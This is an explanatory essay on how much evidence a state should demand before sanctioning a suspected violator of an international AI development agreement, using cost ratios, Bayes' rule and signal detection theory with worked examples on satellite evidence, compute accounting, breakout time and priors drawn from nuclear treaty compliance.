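# How much evidence a state should demand before acting on a suspected violation of an AI agreement

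## The decision a suspicious state faces

An agreement to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would need to settle what a state should do when it suspects another of cheating, a problem as old as arms control. The parties would monitor each other and sometimes find activity that looked like a violation but might have an innocent explanation. A state that acted on such a finding might punish a state that had kept its word, while a state that did not act might let a cheat carry on. Demanding more evidence before acting makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely.

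Suppose two states, A and B, have an agreement that bans large training runs unless the state conducting them has declared them to the other parties. A training run produces an AI model by having thousands of specialised chips process enormous quantities of data for weeks or months, and more computing tends to produce a more capable model. Satellite images of B show A's analysts a new windowless building with its own electrical substation and rows of cooling units on the roof. The building is not on any list B has provided. It may house a secret training run, or it may be an ordinary cloud facility, which stores files and runs websites and business software for paying customers. The agreement does not restrict cloud facilities, but they look much the same from above as buildings used for training.

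### Four possible outcomes

Acting on the images could mean anything from requesting an explanation to attacking the building. Suppose it means imposing sanctions that cut B off from imported chips, replacement parts and foreign engineers. Waiting means holding off on sanctions while A collects more evidence. A has to choose without knowing whether B is conducting a banned training run.

| | B is violating the agreement | B is complying |
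|---|---|---|
| A acts | A stops or slows the violation, and pays for the sanctions | False alarm: A harms a state that kept its word |
| A waits | Miss: B moves closer to the banned capability | The agreement carries on as before |

A *false alarm* is acting against a party that is complying. B's cloud company loses its suppliers, the company's customers lose a service, and A's own exporters lose sales. The political damage may well last longer. B learns that compliance does not protect it, which weakens its reasons to keep complying, and other governments will give less weight to A's next accusation. The most damaging recent example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States and its allies justified by claiming that Iraq had stocks of banned weapons, which turned out not to exist.

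A *miss* is failing to act against a party that is violating the agreement. A miss lets B get closer to a capability that A has agreed to do without, and A falls behind because it kept its promise. If the capability is dangerous in anyone's hands, for instance because its makers cannot control it, every other country bears the risk too. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a very large programme to make them. Western governments had suspicions, but they grasped the programme's scale only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

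The other two outcomes in the table also have downsides for A. If A sanctions a guilty B, the sanctions still cost A money, may provoke retaliation, and may fail. If A waits and B is innocent, A only has to pay for monitoring and tolerate the discomfort of not being sure. A loses the least in this outcome, which should also be the most common of the four under a working agreement.

Real cases are less tidy than the table. B might have slightly exceeded a limit through a clerical error, or a company might have broken the rules without the government's knowledge. The yes-or-no version is still the right place to start, because it separates how likely B is to be guilty from how bad it would be to get the answer wrong, which arguments about cheating tend to conflate.

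Before the images arrive, A already has some view of how likely B is to cheat. The *prior* is the probability of a violation before A considers the new evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability afterward. Suppose A's analysts think that 5 of 100 states in B's position would be cheating. Suppose also that 4 of those 5 would have a building like the one in the images, as would 19 of the 95 honest states, since cloud computing is a large and ordinary business. A can then narrow the 100 states to the 23 with such a building. Four of those 23 are cheating, so the posterior is 4/23, or about 17 percent. That is more than three times the prior of 5 percent, but B is still probably innocent. Whether 17 percent is enough to justify sanctions depends on the costs in the table, which a short formula converts into an evidence threshold.

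### What an agreement would restrict, and what monitoring would find

Nothing that the United States and China had announced by late 2026 would forbid B's training run. The two governments held a first AI dialogue within their trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Their leaders then agreed on a channel for serious AI incidents, although Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

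Some proposed agreements would set firmer limits. Most of these focus on computing power, because it is easier to measure than a model's abilities. One kind of rule would cap the total computing used in a single training run. Another would require states to declare how many chips they hold and where, and might also cap the number. A cap on computing becomes less effective as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less of it, so some proposals would also forbid certain research into more efficient training.

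In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, examine how states could check such rules. They define verification as the processes and tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules. This is a modest standard, but most of the methods they describe could not meet a higher one. One method is "compute accounting", in which a data centre's operator keeps a register of what its chips have done and inspectors check it, perhaps by repeating some of the work. The operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a banned training run to have taken place.

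Over a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the register convincingly accounts for 95 percent of them, 360,000 are left over. Those hours might be idle time or faulty records, or they might be one month's share of a secret run that B has spread over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, and that inspectors may therefore have to watch fairly small data centres. How strongly a gap in the register suggests a violation depends on how often honest data centres leave gaps of the same size.

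The building in A's satellite images is a harder case because B keeps no register there that A can inspect. Scher and Thiergart think covert data centres may be difficult to detect, and they put more trust in tracking chips from the factory onwards. For A, that would mean checking whether any chips disappeared on their way to B's declared sites. A shortfall of several thousand would add to the suspicion, though private dealers could have caused it by smuggling chips without any order from B's government. Interviews and whistleblower reports might come closest to settling the matter, if anyone inside the building is willing to talk and A has reason to believe them.

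Much of the technical equipment is also unfinished. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras as soon as governments let them in, but Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they covered needed years of further research. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes both Chinese and Western scholars, describe the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and still call for more research and testing to find arrangements that both countries could accept. A state that waits for monitoring to deliver proof will usually not get it.

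### After detection

Scher and Thiergart deliberately leave enforcement aside, as much of the writing on verification does. The American strategist Fred Iklé complained of the same omission in work on nuclear weapons in his 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?" Governments and their experts, he observed, had put great effort into detecting violations but had given little thought to what the injured state would do next. He argued that a government tempted to cheat compares what it stands to gain with the response it expects, so detection deters it only if it believes that something damaging will follow. Iklé doubted that a damaging response would always follow, because leaders have a strong incentive to find the evidence inconclusive when responding would be a heavy burden.

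That doubt raises the question of an evidence threshold. If A has never settled how much evidence is enough, officials who would rather not act can always ask for more. Conversely, a government that has already decided to act can find almost any evidence sufficient, and Iraq is the obvious warning.

Much also depends on who judges whether a violation occurred. A might judge alone, using its own satellites and spies. This is the quickest arrangement, and it lets A rely on secrets it would never share, but it makes A the judge in its own case, and outsiders cannot tell whether A believes its accusation or is making it because it is convenient.

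A and B might instead refer the matter to a joint body. The United States and the Soviet Union created one in 1972, the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both sides raised suspicions in private and asked for explanations. It cleared up some misunderstandings but could not rule against either country, because both had to agree to its decisions.

The remaining possibility is a council of many states that votes on the evidence, as the 35-member board of the International Atomic Energy Agency does when inspectors report that a country may have broken its nuclear commitments. A council's finding carries more weight with third countries than A's word alone. But A has to share intelligence with governments it may not trust, some of which may be friendly to B, and the members have to meet, argue and perhaps send inspectors before they vote. An agreement can specify in advance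 how much evidence the council needs. It also has to allow for the time the council takes, because if B is guilty, it gets closer to its goal in the meantime.

### The time left for deciding

State A can still correct a miss after deciding to wait. It can hold off in April and impose sanctions in June, and it will have lost little if June is early enough. Three quantities determine how long it can wait.

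*Breakout time* is the time a violator needs to get from permitted activity to the capability the agreement exists to prevent. That capability might be superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo 2026) reports that bills in the United States and Britain already seek to ban it. Breakout time depends heavily on what B may lawfully own. If the banned model takes 60 million chip-hours to train, B needs 6,000 hours (a little over eight months) with 10,000 chips, but 1,500 hours (about two months) with 40,000. A ceiling on chip stocks is therefore useful even if B is determined to cheat, because it slows the cheating.

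*Detection time* is the time from the start of a violation to the first usable evidence of it. In A's case, that evidence is the satellite images, which don't prove a violation but give A something to investigate.

*Response lead time* is the time from a decision to respond until the response impedes the violation. Sanctions can become law in a day, but if B already has the chips for a training run, the run will continue until they begin to fail and B runs out of spares, so the lead time lasts until then.

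The time left for deciding is what remains of the breakout time once the other two have taken their share:

time left for deciding = breakout time − detection time − response lead time

Suppose that B needs 12 months, that A gets its first usable evidence after 5, and that sanctions take 3 months to work. A then has 12 − 5 − 3 = 4 months to investigate, consult and decide.

| Months 0 to 5 | Months 5 to 9 | Months 9 to 12 |
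|---|---|---|
| Detection time: B is cheating and A has no usable evidence | Time left for deciding: A investigates and consults, and must decide by month 9 | Response lead time: the sanctions begin to bite just before B would have finished |

If the evidence had arrived in month 10 instead, the result would be minus one month. Sanctions could then punish B or make its next project harder, but they would come too late to stop B from gaining the capability. Even with the full four months, a council that needs ten weeks to send inspectors and hold a vote would use more than half of them.

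The table includes information that A lacks. A does not know when month 0 was, or whether B is violating the agreement at all. A also has to estimate the breakout time, and modest errors in that estimate have large effects. If B needs 9 months where A assumed 12, the time left for deciding shrinks from four months to one. Progress in AI tends to shorten the breakout time, because every improvement in training methods lets B reach the same capability with fewer chip-hours.

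Cold War governments often had more time to decide. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow an early-warning radar. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States protested for six years, partly through the Standing Consultative Commission, until Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 with the radar still unfinished. Waiting did the United States little harm, because the radar was a huge structure that took years to build and satellites could watch it the whole time. A secret training run might take only months, and the building that housed it would look the same from above whether the run had just begun or was nearly over.

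## The rule that turns costs into an evidence threshold

State A's satellite images raised the probability that B is cheating from 5 percent to about 17 percent. That is enough to justify sanctions if imposing them would harm A less on average than holding off, since A might be wrong either way. For now, we assume that A must decide once, on the evidence it has, and that sanctions are its only possible response. If A could wait for more evidence or choose a milder response, the same logic would apply, but the calculation would be longer.

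### The action probability

A needs two numbers, one for each mistake. The net false-alarm cost, F, is how much worse off A would be if it sanctioned an innocent B than if it left an innocent B alone. The net miss cost, M, is how much worse off A would be if it left a guilty B alone than if it sanctioned a guilty B. Suppose A's officials settle on F = 20 and M = 80, so they regard a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. These figures, like all the others in this running example, are invented. The units could be billions of dollars or points on a scale the officials devise, because only the ratio of F to M affects the result.

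Write p for the posterior, the probability that B is cheating once A has considered the images. If A acts, it makes a mistake only if B is innocent, so acting costs (1 − p) × F on average. If A waits, it makes a mistake only if B is guilty, so waiting costs p × M. Acting is cheaper when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

and collecting the terms in p turns this into

p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the *action probability*, the posterior above which a given response costs less, on average, than doing nothing. In the example it is 20 / (20 + 80), or 20 percent. At exactly 20 percent, acting costs 0.8 × 20 = 16 and waiting costs 0.2 × 80 = 16, so A has no reason to prefer either. At about 17 percent, acting costs about 16.5 and waiting about 13.9, so A should wait, though it is a close call.

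If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the two risks balance at a 20 percent probability of violation, where the state is four times as likely to be innocent as guilty. Sanctioning a state on those odds may sound reckless, but doctors act on much lower probabilities. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives the example of ordering further examinations when the probability of breast cancer reaches 5 percent, because another scan is a small burden compared with an undetected tumour. Sanctions are a much heavier response than a scan, so a threshold of 20 percent is consistent with that practice.

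Both costs have to be net of what happens when A decides correctly, because correct decisions have costs too. Suppose the officials had started by putting a cost on each of the four outcomes:

| | B is violating the agreement | B is complying |
|---|---|---|
| A acts | 40 | 21 |
| A waits | 120 | 1 |

The 40 covers lost trade, retaliation and the chance that the sanctions fail, and the 1 covers monitoring. Subtracting within each column gives M = 120 − 40 = 80 and F = 21 − 1 = 20. An official who skipped the subtraction would get 21 / (21 + 120), or about 15 percent, and would wrongly conclude that the images justify sanctions. That calculation counts the whole 120 against waiting, although acting would have spared A only 80 of it.

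The subtraction matters most when a response is unlikely to work. If sanctions would come too late to slow B's training run, sanctioning a guilty B leaves A no better off than doing nothing. M is then zero or negative, and A should not impose sanctions even if it is certain B is cheating. Sanctions may still be worthwhile if A expects them to discourage other cheats, and M should include that benefit.

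Past agreements give little guidance on how large M should be for AI. An article in War on the Rocks argues that AI verification can borrow arms control's methods but not its strategic assumptions. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, whereas a race to build AI might leave the winner with a lasting monopoly. A government that took this view would put M far above 80. At M = 380, the action probability would be 20/400, or 5 percent, which is A's prior. A would then be at the threshold for sanctioning B before it received any images. Anyone who proposes a very large M should say whether they accept that consequence. States will often disagree about M, and agreeing on a common figure is a separate problem.

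### How strong the evidence has to be

If the action probability is 20 percent, A's leaders must be at least 20 percent sure of a violation, taking everything into account, before they act. But the people who design the monitoring need to know how much the new evidence must add to what A already believed.

The *likelihood ratio* measures this. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if there is a violation than if there is none. On A's earlier figures, 80 percent of cheating states and 20 percent of honest ones would have such a building, so its likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4.

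Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds. The odds of a violation are its probability divided by the probability that there is none, so a prior of 5 percent means odds of 5 to 95, or 1/19. The rule is then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For the building, this gives 1/19 × 4 = 4/19, or 4 guilty states for every 19 innocent ones. That is 4 guilty states in every 23, the same result A reached earlier by counting.

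The condition for acting also has an odds form. A posterior above F / (F + M) is the same thing as posterior odds above F/M. Replacing the posterior odds with the product above, and moving the prior odds to the other side, gives the full rule. A should act when

likelihood ratio > (F / M) × (1 − prior) / prior

The right-hand side is the *evidence threshold*, the likelihood ratio needed to raise the prior to the action probability. In the example, the threshold is 20/80 × 95/5 = 0.25 × 19 = 4.75, slightly above the building's ratio of 4.

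A's greater fear of a miss divides the threshold by four, but its belief that B is probably honest multiplies it by 19. A different prior would change the second factor. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter that derives this rule, describes the same conflict for airport baggage screeners. Missing a bomb would be so terrible that they should react to slight evidence, but bombs are so rare that they should demand a lot of it.

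Further evidence can raise the likelihood ratio above the threshold of 4.75. Suppose A also finds that several thousand chips went missing on their way to B, and that such a shortfall is twice as likely if B is violating the agreement as if it isn't. If the two clues are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 4 × 2 = 8, which gives a posterior of 8/27, or about 30 percent. But they might not be independent. A boom in B's honest cloud industry could explain both the new building and more chip smuggling, and then the shortfall would multiply the ratio by less than two. Swets and colleagues warn that counting the same information twice artificially doubles its effect on the estimate.

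### Turning suspicion into a score

Most evidence of a violation comes in degrees, though some, such as whether a building exists, is yes-or-no. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, complained that arms-control specialists used "detection-talk", which describes a monitoring system as either detecting a violation or not. If evidence is instead treated as a matter of degree, the question becomes how strong it must be before a state should act.

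Suppose A's analysts combine everything they know about a case into a single suspicion score. Violators tend to score higher than honest parties, but an honest party with poor records and a large cloud industry may score higher than a careful violator. Assume that honest parties' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, and that violators' scores follow a bell curve of the same width with a higher mean. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is *d′* ("d prime"). The larger d′ is, the less the curves overlap and the better the evidence separates violators from honest parties.

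In the running example d′ is 2, so about 2 percent of honest parties score higher than the average violator, and about 2 percent of violators score lower than the average honest party. That is quite good evidence. If A had one score from a violator and one from an honest party, and guessed that the higher score was the violator's, it would be right about 92 percent of the time.

To turn scores into decisions, A chooses a *cut-off* and treats any score above it as an alarm that it acts on. The *hit rate* is the share of violations that trigger an alarm, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of compliant cases that do. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates. A would still have to choose a cut-off if it used a more sophisticated scoring method. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, similarly argues that when algorithms screen airline passengers, the scores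 of dangerous and harmless people will overlap however accurate the algorithm is, so someone has to set a cut-off.

This framework is called signal detection theory, and it came from military electronics. A radar operator who sees a faint blip has to decide whether it is an aircraft or noise. According to Acoustics Today (2021), the theory developed in the 1950s in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers on ideal detectors. Swets and colleagues credit Peterson, Birdsall and Fox with deriving the formula for the best threshold in 1954. The formula multiplies the ratio of the prior probabilities by a ratio of benefits and costs, which is the evidence threshold above in different symbols. Two other members of the Michigan circle, David Green and John Swets, extended the theory to human sight and hearing, and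 their 1966 book became a standard reference.

In 2000, Swets, the psychologist Robyn Dawes and the law professor John Monahan argued that diagnosticians in many fields had tried to make their evidence more accurate but had seldom worked out where to set the cut-off. O'Neill had already applied the theory to arms control. Until then, its main users in that field had been seismologists trying to tell nuclear tests from earthquakes.

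To find A's cut-off, one more formula is needed. The likelihood ratio of a score is the height of the violators' curve at that score divided by the height of the honest parties' curve. For two bell curves of equal width, a score of x has a likelihood ratio of

exp(d′ × x − d′² / 2)

where exp is the exponential function. Setting this equal to the evidence threshold and taking natural logarithms gives the cut-off c, in the form that Landy derives:

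c = d′ / 2 + ln(evidence threshold) / d′

For A, that is 2/2 + ln(4.75)/2 = 1 + 0.78 = 1.78. This is well above 1, the midpoint between the two curves, because B was unlikely to be cheating in the first place. Only this last step depends on the bell curves. The evidence threshold of 4.75 holds for any evidence whose likelihood ratio A can estimate.

### What the best cut-off achieves

With a cut-off of 1.78, the hit rate is 59 percent and the false-alarm rate is 3.8 percent. Imagine 1,000 cases like B's, of which 50 are violations:

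| | 50 violations | 950 compliant cases |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm: A acts | 29 hits | 36 false alarms |
| No alarm: A waits | 21 misses | 914 correctly left alone |

Before rounding, the misses cost A about 1,650 in total and the false alarms about 715, an average of 2.4 per case. If A never acted, it would miss all 50 violations, at an average cost of 4 per case. If it always acted, it would sanction 950 honest states, at an average cost of 19 per case. Monitoring with this cut-off therefore reduces A's losses by about 40 percent compared with never acting, and no other cut-off would reduce them more.

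This policy misses two violations in five, and more than half of its alarms are false. It makes 56 mistakes in 1,000 cases, slightly more than the 50 that would result from never acting. A government that judged its analysts by the percentage of cases they got right would have them raise the cut-off until an alarm went off only when guilt was more likely than innocence. That would reduce the mistakes to about 40 in 1,000 cases but increase the average cost to 2.9, because more of the mistakes would be misses. Swets and colleagues mention the percentage of correct decisions as a possible goal but call it not very useful, because it ignores the balance between the two kinds of error.

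The share of alarms that are true is 29 out of 65, or 45 percent. That seems to conflict with an action probability of 20 percent, because A apparently acts only when it is far surer than it needs to be. The explanation is that 20 percent applies to a case exactly at the cut-off, while 45 percent is an average over all the cases above it:

| Suspicion score | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
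| 1.00 | 1 | 5% |
| 1.78 (the cut-off) | 4.75 | 20% |
| 2.50 | 20 | 51% |
| 3.00 | 55 | 74% |

A case that scores 1.78 is barely worth acting on. Most alarms come from higher scores, some much higher, so the average alarm is 45 percent likely to be a violation. If A raised its cut-off to 45 percent, it would discard cases that are between 20 and 45 percent likely to be violations, where acting is better on average than waiting.

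A council should therefore ask for the score itself. If A reports only that its system raised an alarm, the council has to use the likelihood ratio for alarms in general, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, or about 16. That ratio would greatly exaggerate the evidence in a case that scored 1.8 and understate it in a case that scored 3.

The share of true alarms still helps people choose a threshold. In an experiment in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, participants set the threshold of a system that warned of faults. Every group set it wrongly, but participants who knew how likely a fault was with and without a warning came closest. Those who had learned the system's hit and false-alarm rates did worse. Officials negotiating an agreement might likewise choose a worse threshold if their advisers gave them only those two rates, which don't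 reflect how rare violations are.

### Better evidence and a different cut-off

A could respond to its 21 misses by lowering the cut-off or by improving its monitoring. A graph called the *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic") shows how the results differ. It plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. The curve starts in the lower left corner, where A never acts and both rates are zero, and bows upward to the upper right corner, where A always acts and both rates are 100 percent. If the evidence were no better than guesswork, the curve would be a straight diagonal, because honest parties would set off alarms as often as violators.

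Changing the cut-off moves A along its curve. The slope at each point equals the likelihood ratio at that cut-off, so 4.75 can be checked without algebra. Where the slope is 4.75, lowering the cut-off slightly adds 4.75 times as much to the hit rate as to the false-alarm rate. Suppose A accepts an extra 0.1 percentage points of false alarms. In 100,000 cases, of which 5,000 are violations, that means 95 more false alarms, at a cost of 95 × 20 = 1,900. The hit rate rises by 0.475 points, so A catches about 24 more violations, which saves it the same 1,900. A would gain by slightly loosening a stricter cut-off or tightening a laxer one.

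Better monitoring lifts the whole curve, which means a higher hit rate at any given false-alarm rate. Suppose inspections and chip tracking raise d′ from 2 to 3. The evidence threshold stays at 4.75 because the costs and the prior haven't changed, but the matching cut-off is now 2.02. The hit rate rises to 84 percent, the false-alarm rate falls to 2.2 percent, and the average cost drops from 2.4 to 1.1. With d′ still at 2, moving the cut-off could have improved one rate only by worsening the other.

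A single number for the quality of monitoring does not show this difference. O'Neill describes a scale that American intelligence agencies used in 1979, which graded verification by the probability of detecting a violation. Monitoring that would detect at least 90 percent of violations was graded "high confidence". O'Neill points out that an agency could score perfectly on this scale by declaring a violation however weak the evidence was. In the running example, A could reach 90 percent with its existing monitoring by lowering its cut-off to about 0.7, but it would then sanction roughly a quarter of all honest states.

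The distinction also matters for judging what governments learn from their failures. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) suggests that intelligence agencies move their cut-off after a publicised error and so make the opposite error more likely. American agencies missed the attacks of September 2001 and soon afterwards raised a false alarm about Iraq's weapons. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the USS *Stark*, whose crew had tracked the aircraft without judging it hostile, and killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the crew of another American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland offers the link as speculation, and two pairs of events cannot establish it, but laboratory experiments do show that people shift their cut-offs when the costs of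 the two errors change. If that happened here, the agencies and crews became more willing to treat activity as a threat but no better at telling threats from harmless activity.

People without an agreed cut-off will each set their own. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians which ones had cracks. Swets and colleagues plotted the results for the 121 technicians who used ultrasound and the 133 who used eddy currents, another common method. Their false-alarm rates ran from zero to almost 100 percent. Some technicians passed nearly all the specimens and others rejected nearly all of the same ones. Accuracy also varied widely between bases, so better training would have helped, but it would not have settled how much evidence of a crack to require before rejecting a specimen. Inspectors from several countries judging the same data centre would have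 even less reason to agree, unless their governments had fixed a threshold beforehand.

### The cost of demanding near-certainty

Governments often say they will act only on evidence that leaves little room for doubt. O'Neill wrote about Reagan administration officials who wanted verification to keep ambiguous findings to a minimum. In 1987 a presidential commission called for agreements whose monitoring would produce "sufficiently unambiguous" evidence of any major violation. O'Neill objected that existing technology could not guarantee certainty for any agreement then under discussion, and that the demand for certainty gave opponents an attractive slogan for blocking worthwhile agreements.

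Suppose that in the running example, with an agreement in force, A keeps the same monitoring but acts only if it is at least 95 percent sure of a violation. The posterior odds must then be at least 19 to 1. Since the prior odds are 1 to 19, the likelihood ratio must be at least 19 × 19 = 361, which raises the cut-off to 3.94.

| Posterior A requires | Evidence threshold | Cut-off | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Average cost |
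|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always acts) | None | None | 100% | 100% | 19 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 1.37 | 73% | 8.5% | 2.7 |
| 20% | 4.75 | 1.78 | 59% | 3.8% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 19 | 2.47 | 32% | 0.7% | 2.9 |
| 80% | 76 | 3.17 | 12% | 0.08% | 3.5 |
| 95% | 361 | 3.94 | 2.6% | 0.004% | 3.9 |
| Never acts | None | None | 0% | 0% | 4 |

At a 95 percent threshold, A almost never harms an honest state, but it catches only 2.6 percent of violations. Its average cost is 3.9, against 4 for never acting at all, so monitoring brings it almost no benefit. In 1,000 cases, the stricter standard prevents about 36 false alarms, which lowers A's total cost by roughly 715, but adds about 28 misses, which raise it by roughly 2,250. Even if A required only that B be more likely guilty than innocent, it would catch just a third of violations.

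A 95 percent standard could still be right for a state with different costs. The action probability, F / (F + M), reaches 95 percent when F is 19 times M, so with M at 80, a false alarm would have to cost 1,520. That might be realistic if the response were an attack on a nuclear power. But each response needs its own threshold, and 95 percent is hard to defend for sanctions because it implies that a wrongful embargo is 19 times as bad as letting a rival finish a banned AI model.

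Much of the appeal of near-certainty probably comes from criminal trials. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Treating that as a ratio of costs gives an action probability of 10/11, or about 91 percent. Such a standard suits a court because an acquitted thief does limited further damage and the state is far more powerful than the defendant. Neither is true when a government suspects a rival of secretly training a dangerous AI model. The moral objection to punishing the innocent still applies between states, since sanctions on B would hurt people who had no part in the decision to cheat. A government that gives this harm great weight should include it in F, so that other governments can see and dispute it.

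O'Neill distinguishes ambiguity, which is uncertainty about what to believe, from ambivalence, which is uncertainty about what to do. Ambiguity is greatest when A thinks guilt and innocence equally likely. But with an action probability of 20 percent, A has no reason for ambivalence at that point, because acting costs 10 on average and waiting costs 40. A is most ambivalent when it puts the probability of guilt at 20 percent, even though it is then fairly confident that B is innocent. So officials don't need to wait for the ambiguity to clear before deciding.

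The figure of 2.6 percent is rough because it depends on the far tail of the violators' bell curve. Real monitoring may produce decisive evidence more often than a bell curve allows, for instance when an insider defects with documents. If one violation in five came to light that way, a state that insisted on 95 percent would catch that fifth, and its average cost would fall to about 3.2. That is still well above the 2.4 that A can achieve at its proper cut-off without any defectors.

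Smaller departures from the best threshold raise the average cost much less. Requiring 30 percent instead of 20 would raise A's average cost only from 2.37 to 2.46, and requiring 10 percent would raise it to 2.67. A's officials therefore do not need precise values for F and M. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, any estimate between two and a half and nine times would keep A's average cost within about 13 percent of the minimum.

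## How likely cheating was to begin with

A's officials can misjudge their costs by a factor of two and lose little. They could be much further out about the prior, the probability that B was cheating before the images arrived. One official might put it at 1 percent and another at 30 percent, and both could give respectable reasons. With F still at 20 and M at 80, the formula for the evidence threshold gives them very different answers:

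| Prior | Evidence threshold | Best cut-off | Posterior after the building (likelihood ratio 4) | Share of true alarms if the cut-off stays at 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24.75 | 2.60 | 4% | 14% |
| 5% | 4.75 | 1.78 | 17% | 45% |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.73 | 63% | 87% |

The official who starts at 1 percent needs evidence about 25 times as probable if B is cheating as if B is honest. The official who starts at 30 percent is already above the action probability of 20 percent and needs no evidence against B. For this official the required ratio is below 1, which means A should impose sanctions unless it finds something that points to B's innocence.

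The last column describes the same monitoring in every row, with a hit rate of 59 percent and a false-alarm rate of 3.8 percent. At a prior of 1 percent, 10 of every 1,000 states are cheating, and the alarm goes off for 6 of them and for 37 honest states. At a prior of 30 percent, 300 are cheating, and the alarm goes off for 176 of them and for 26 honest states. If A kept its cut-off at 1.78 when 1 percent of states were cheating, it would lose an average of 1.07 per case, compared with 0.80 if it ignored its monitoring.

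People often ignore the prior, which psychologists call *base-rate neglect*. In 1978 Ward Casscells and two colleagues asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely a person who tests positive for a disease is to have it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people. The most common answer was 95 percent, but the correct answer is about 2 percent.

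A minister needs to know what share of flagged states are honest. At a prior of 5 percent, that share is 55 percent for A's system, even though the system flags fewer than 4 in 100 honest states. A minister who hears only the second figure could wrongly conclude that a flagged state is 96 percent likely to be guilty. The mistake is easy to make because analysts can measure a system's error rates, at least in trials, whereas the prior is an opinion that somebody has to defend.

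### Where a prior can come from

The obvious way to estimate how likely a state is to cheat is to look at how often states have broken earlier arms agreements. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) identifies 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Using Bleek's data, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) counts seven that pursued nuclear weapons after promising not to under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT): Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Roughly 185 states have made that promise, so about 4 percent of them broke it in this way.

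Most of the 185 never wanted a bomb or could not have built one. It might be fairer to start from Bleek's 31 countries and remove the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises and the three that never joined (India, Israel and Pakistan). Seven of the remaining 23 is 30 percent. That figure is too high, because Bleek's list includes only countries that showed an interest in nuclear weapons. Still, the choice of comparison group alone can move the prior from 4 percent to 30.

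The number of violators also depends on how a violation is defined. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists eight states whose breaches of inspection rules reached the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The list includes Romania and Egypt, which are not among Baker's seven, and omits Yugoslavia, which is. South Korea appears in both counts, but the undeclared work that inspectors later identified there was small-scale research and not part of a weapons programme.

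Neither count includes violations that nobody discovered. According to Baker, inspectors in the treaty's early decades concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. If they and everyone else missed half of the violators, the true number would be 14 and the share about 8 percent, but nobody can check whether half is the right assumption.

Other records conflict on how often states cheat. Baker reports a wide consensus that the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, mostly complied with the treaties limiting their nuclear arsenals. NIPP (2026), published by an American institute sceptical of arms control, asserts that authoritarian states hostile to the West "typically violate" restrictions that become inconvenient. If that is true and "typically" means more than half the time, A should impose sanctions on such a state as soon as a limit becomes inconvenient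 for it.

Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial Conventional Arms Control in Europe*, judged about half of 37 European agreements on conventional forces since 1918 to be successes and a third to be complete failures. But an agreement can fail without cheating, for instance when a party openly withdraws, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often parties cheated.

A first AI agreement would have no compliance record of its own, and existing understandings will not provide one quickly. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that Berkowitz reported in September 2026 commits the United States and China to talk, which leaves little to cheat on. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the November understanding on military decisions would work. The nuclear record is a doubtful substitute because most NPT members had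 no weapons programme to give up, whereas an AI agreement would matter most for the few countries with leading AI industries.

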